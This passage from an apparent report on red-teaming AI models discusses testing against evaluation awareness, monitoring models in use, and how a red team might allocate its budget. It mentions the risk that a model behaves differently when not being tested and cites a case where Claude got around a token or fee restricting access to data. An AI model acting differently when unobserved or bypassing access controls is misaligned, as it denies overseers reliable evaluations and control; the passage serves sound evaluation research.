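Red teams can repeat tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, or start tests from records of real use. They can also monitor the model as it works. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder failures found partly through such monitoring, including cases where Claude got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. None of these methods can prove that a model behaves the same when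 nobody is testing it.

### Where a red team should spend its budget

If the pattern holds, a red team should stop adding runs to a search once it finds little, and spend the money on new surfaces, new oracles and people who look for behaviour that no existing test covers. When anyone describes a new class of failure, the team should search its old transcripts for it straight away, as Anthropic did in July. It should test each fix on scenarios written by someone who hasn't seen the training data. A clean report should list the classes tested, the number of tests and the bound for each, and the known surfaces that nobody tested.

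If the pattern failed, the right change to red-teaming would depend on how it failed. If narrow fixes carried over reliably, developers could just train on each reported example, which would save time and money. If broad automated searches regularly found and explained new classes, more computing power would be worth buying, and people would be most useful for checking the results. If failures didn't cluster into classes at all, hunting for variants would waste time, and the team would do better to sample widely from real use, monitor the model while it works, and limit the damage any single action can do.
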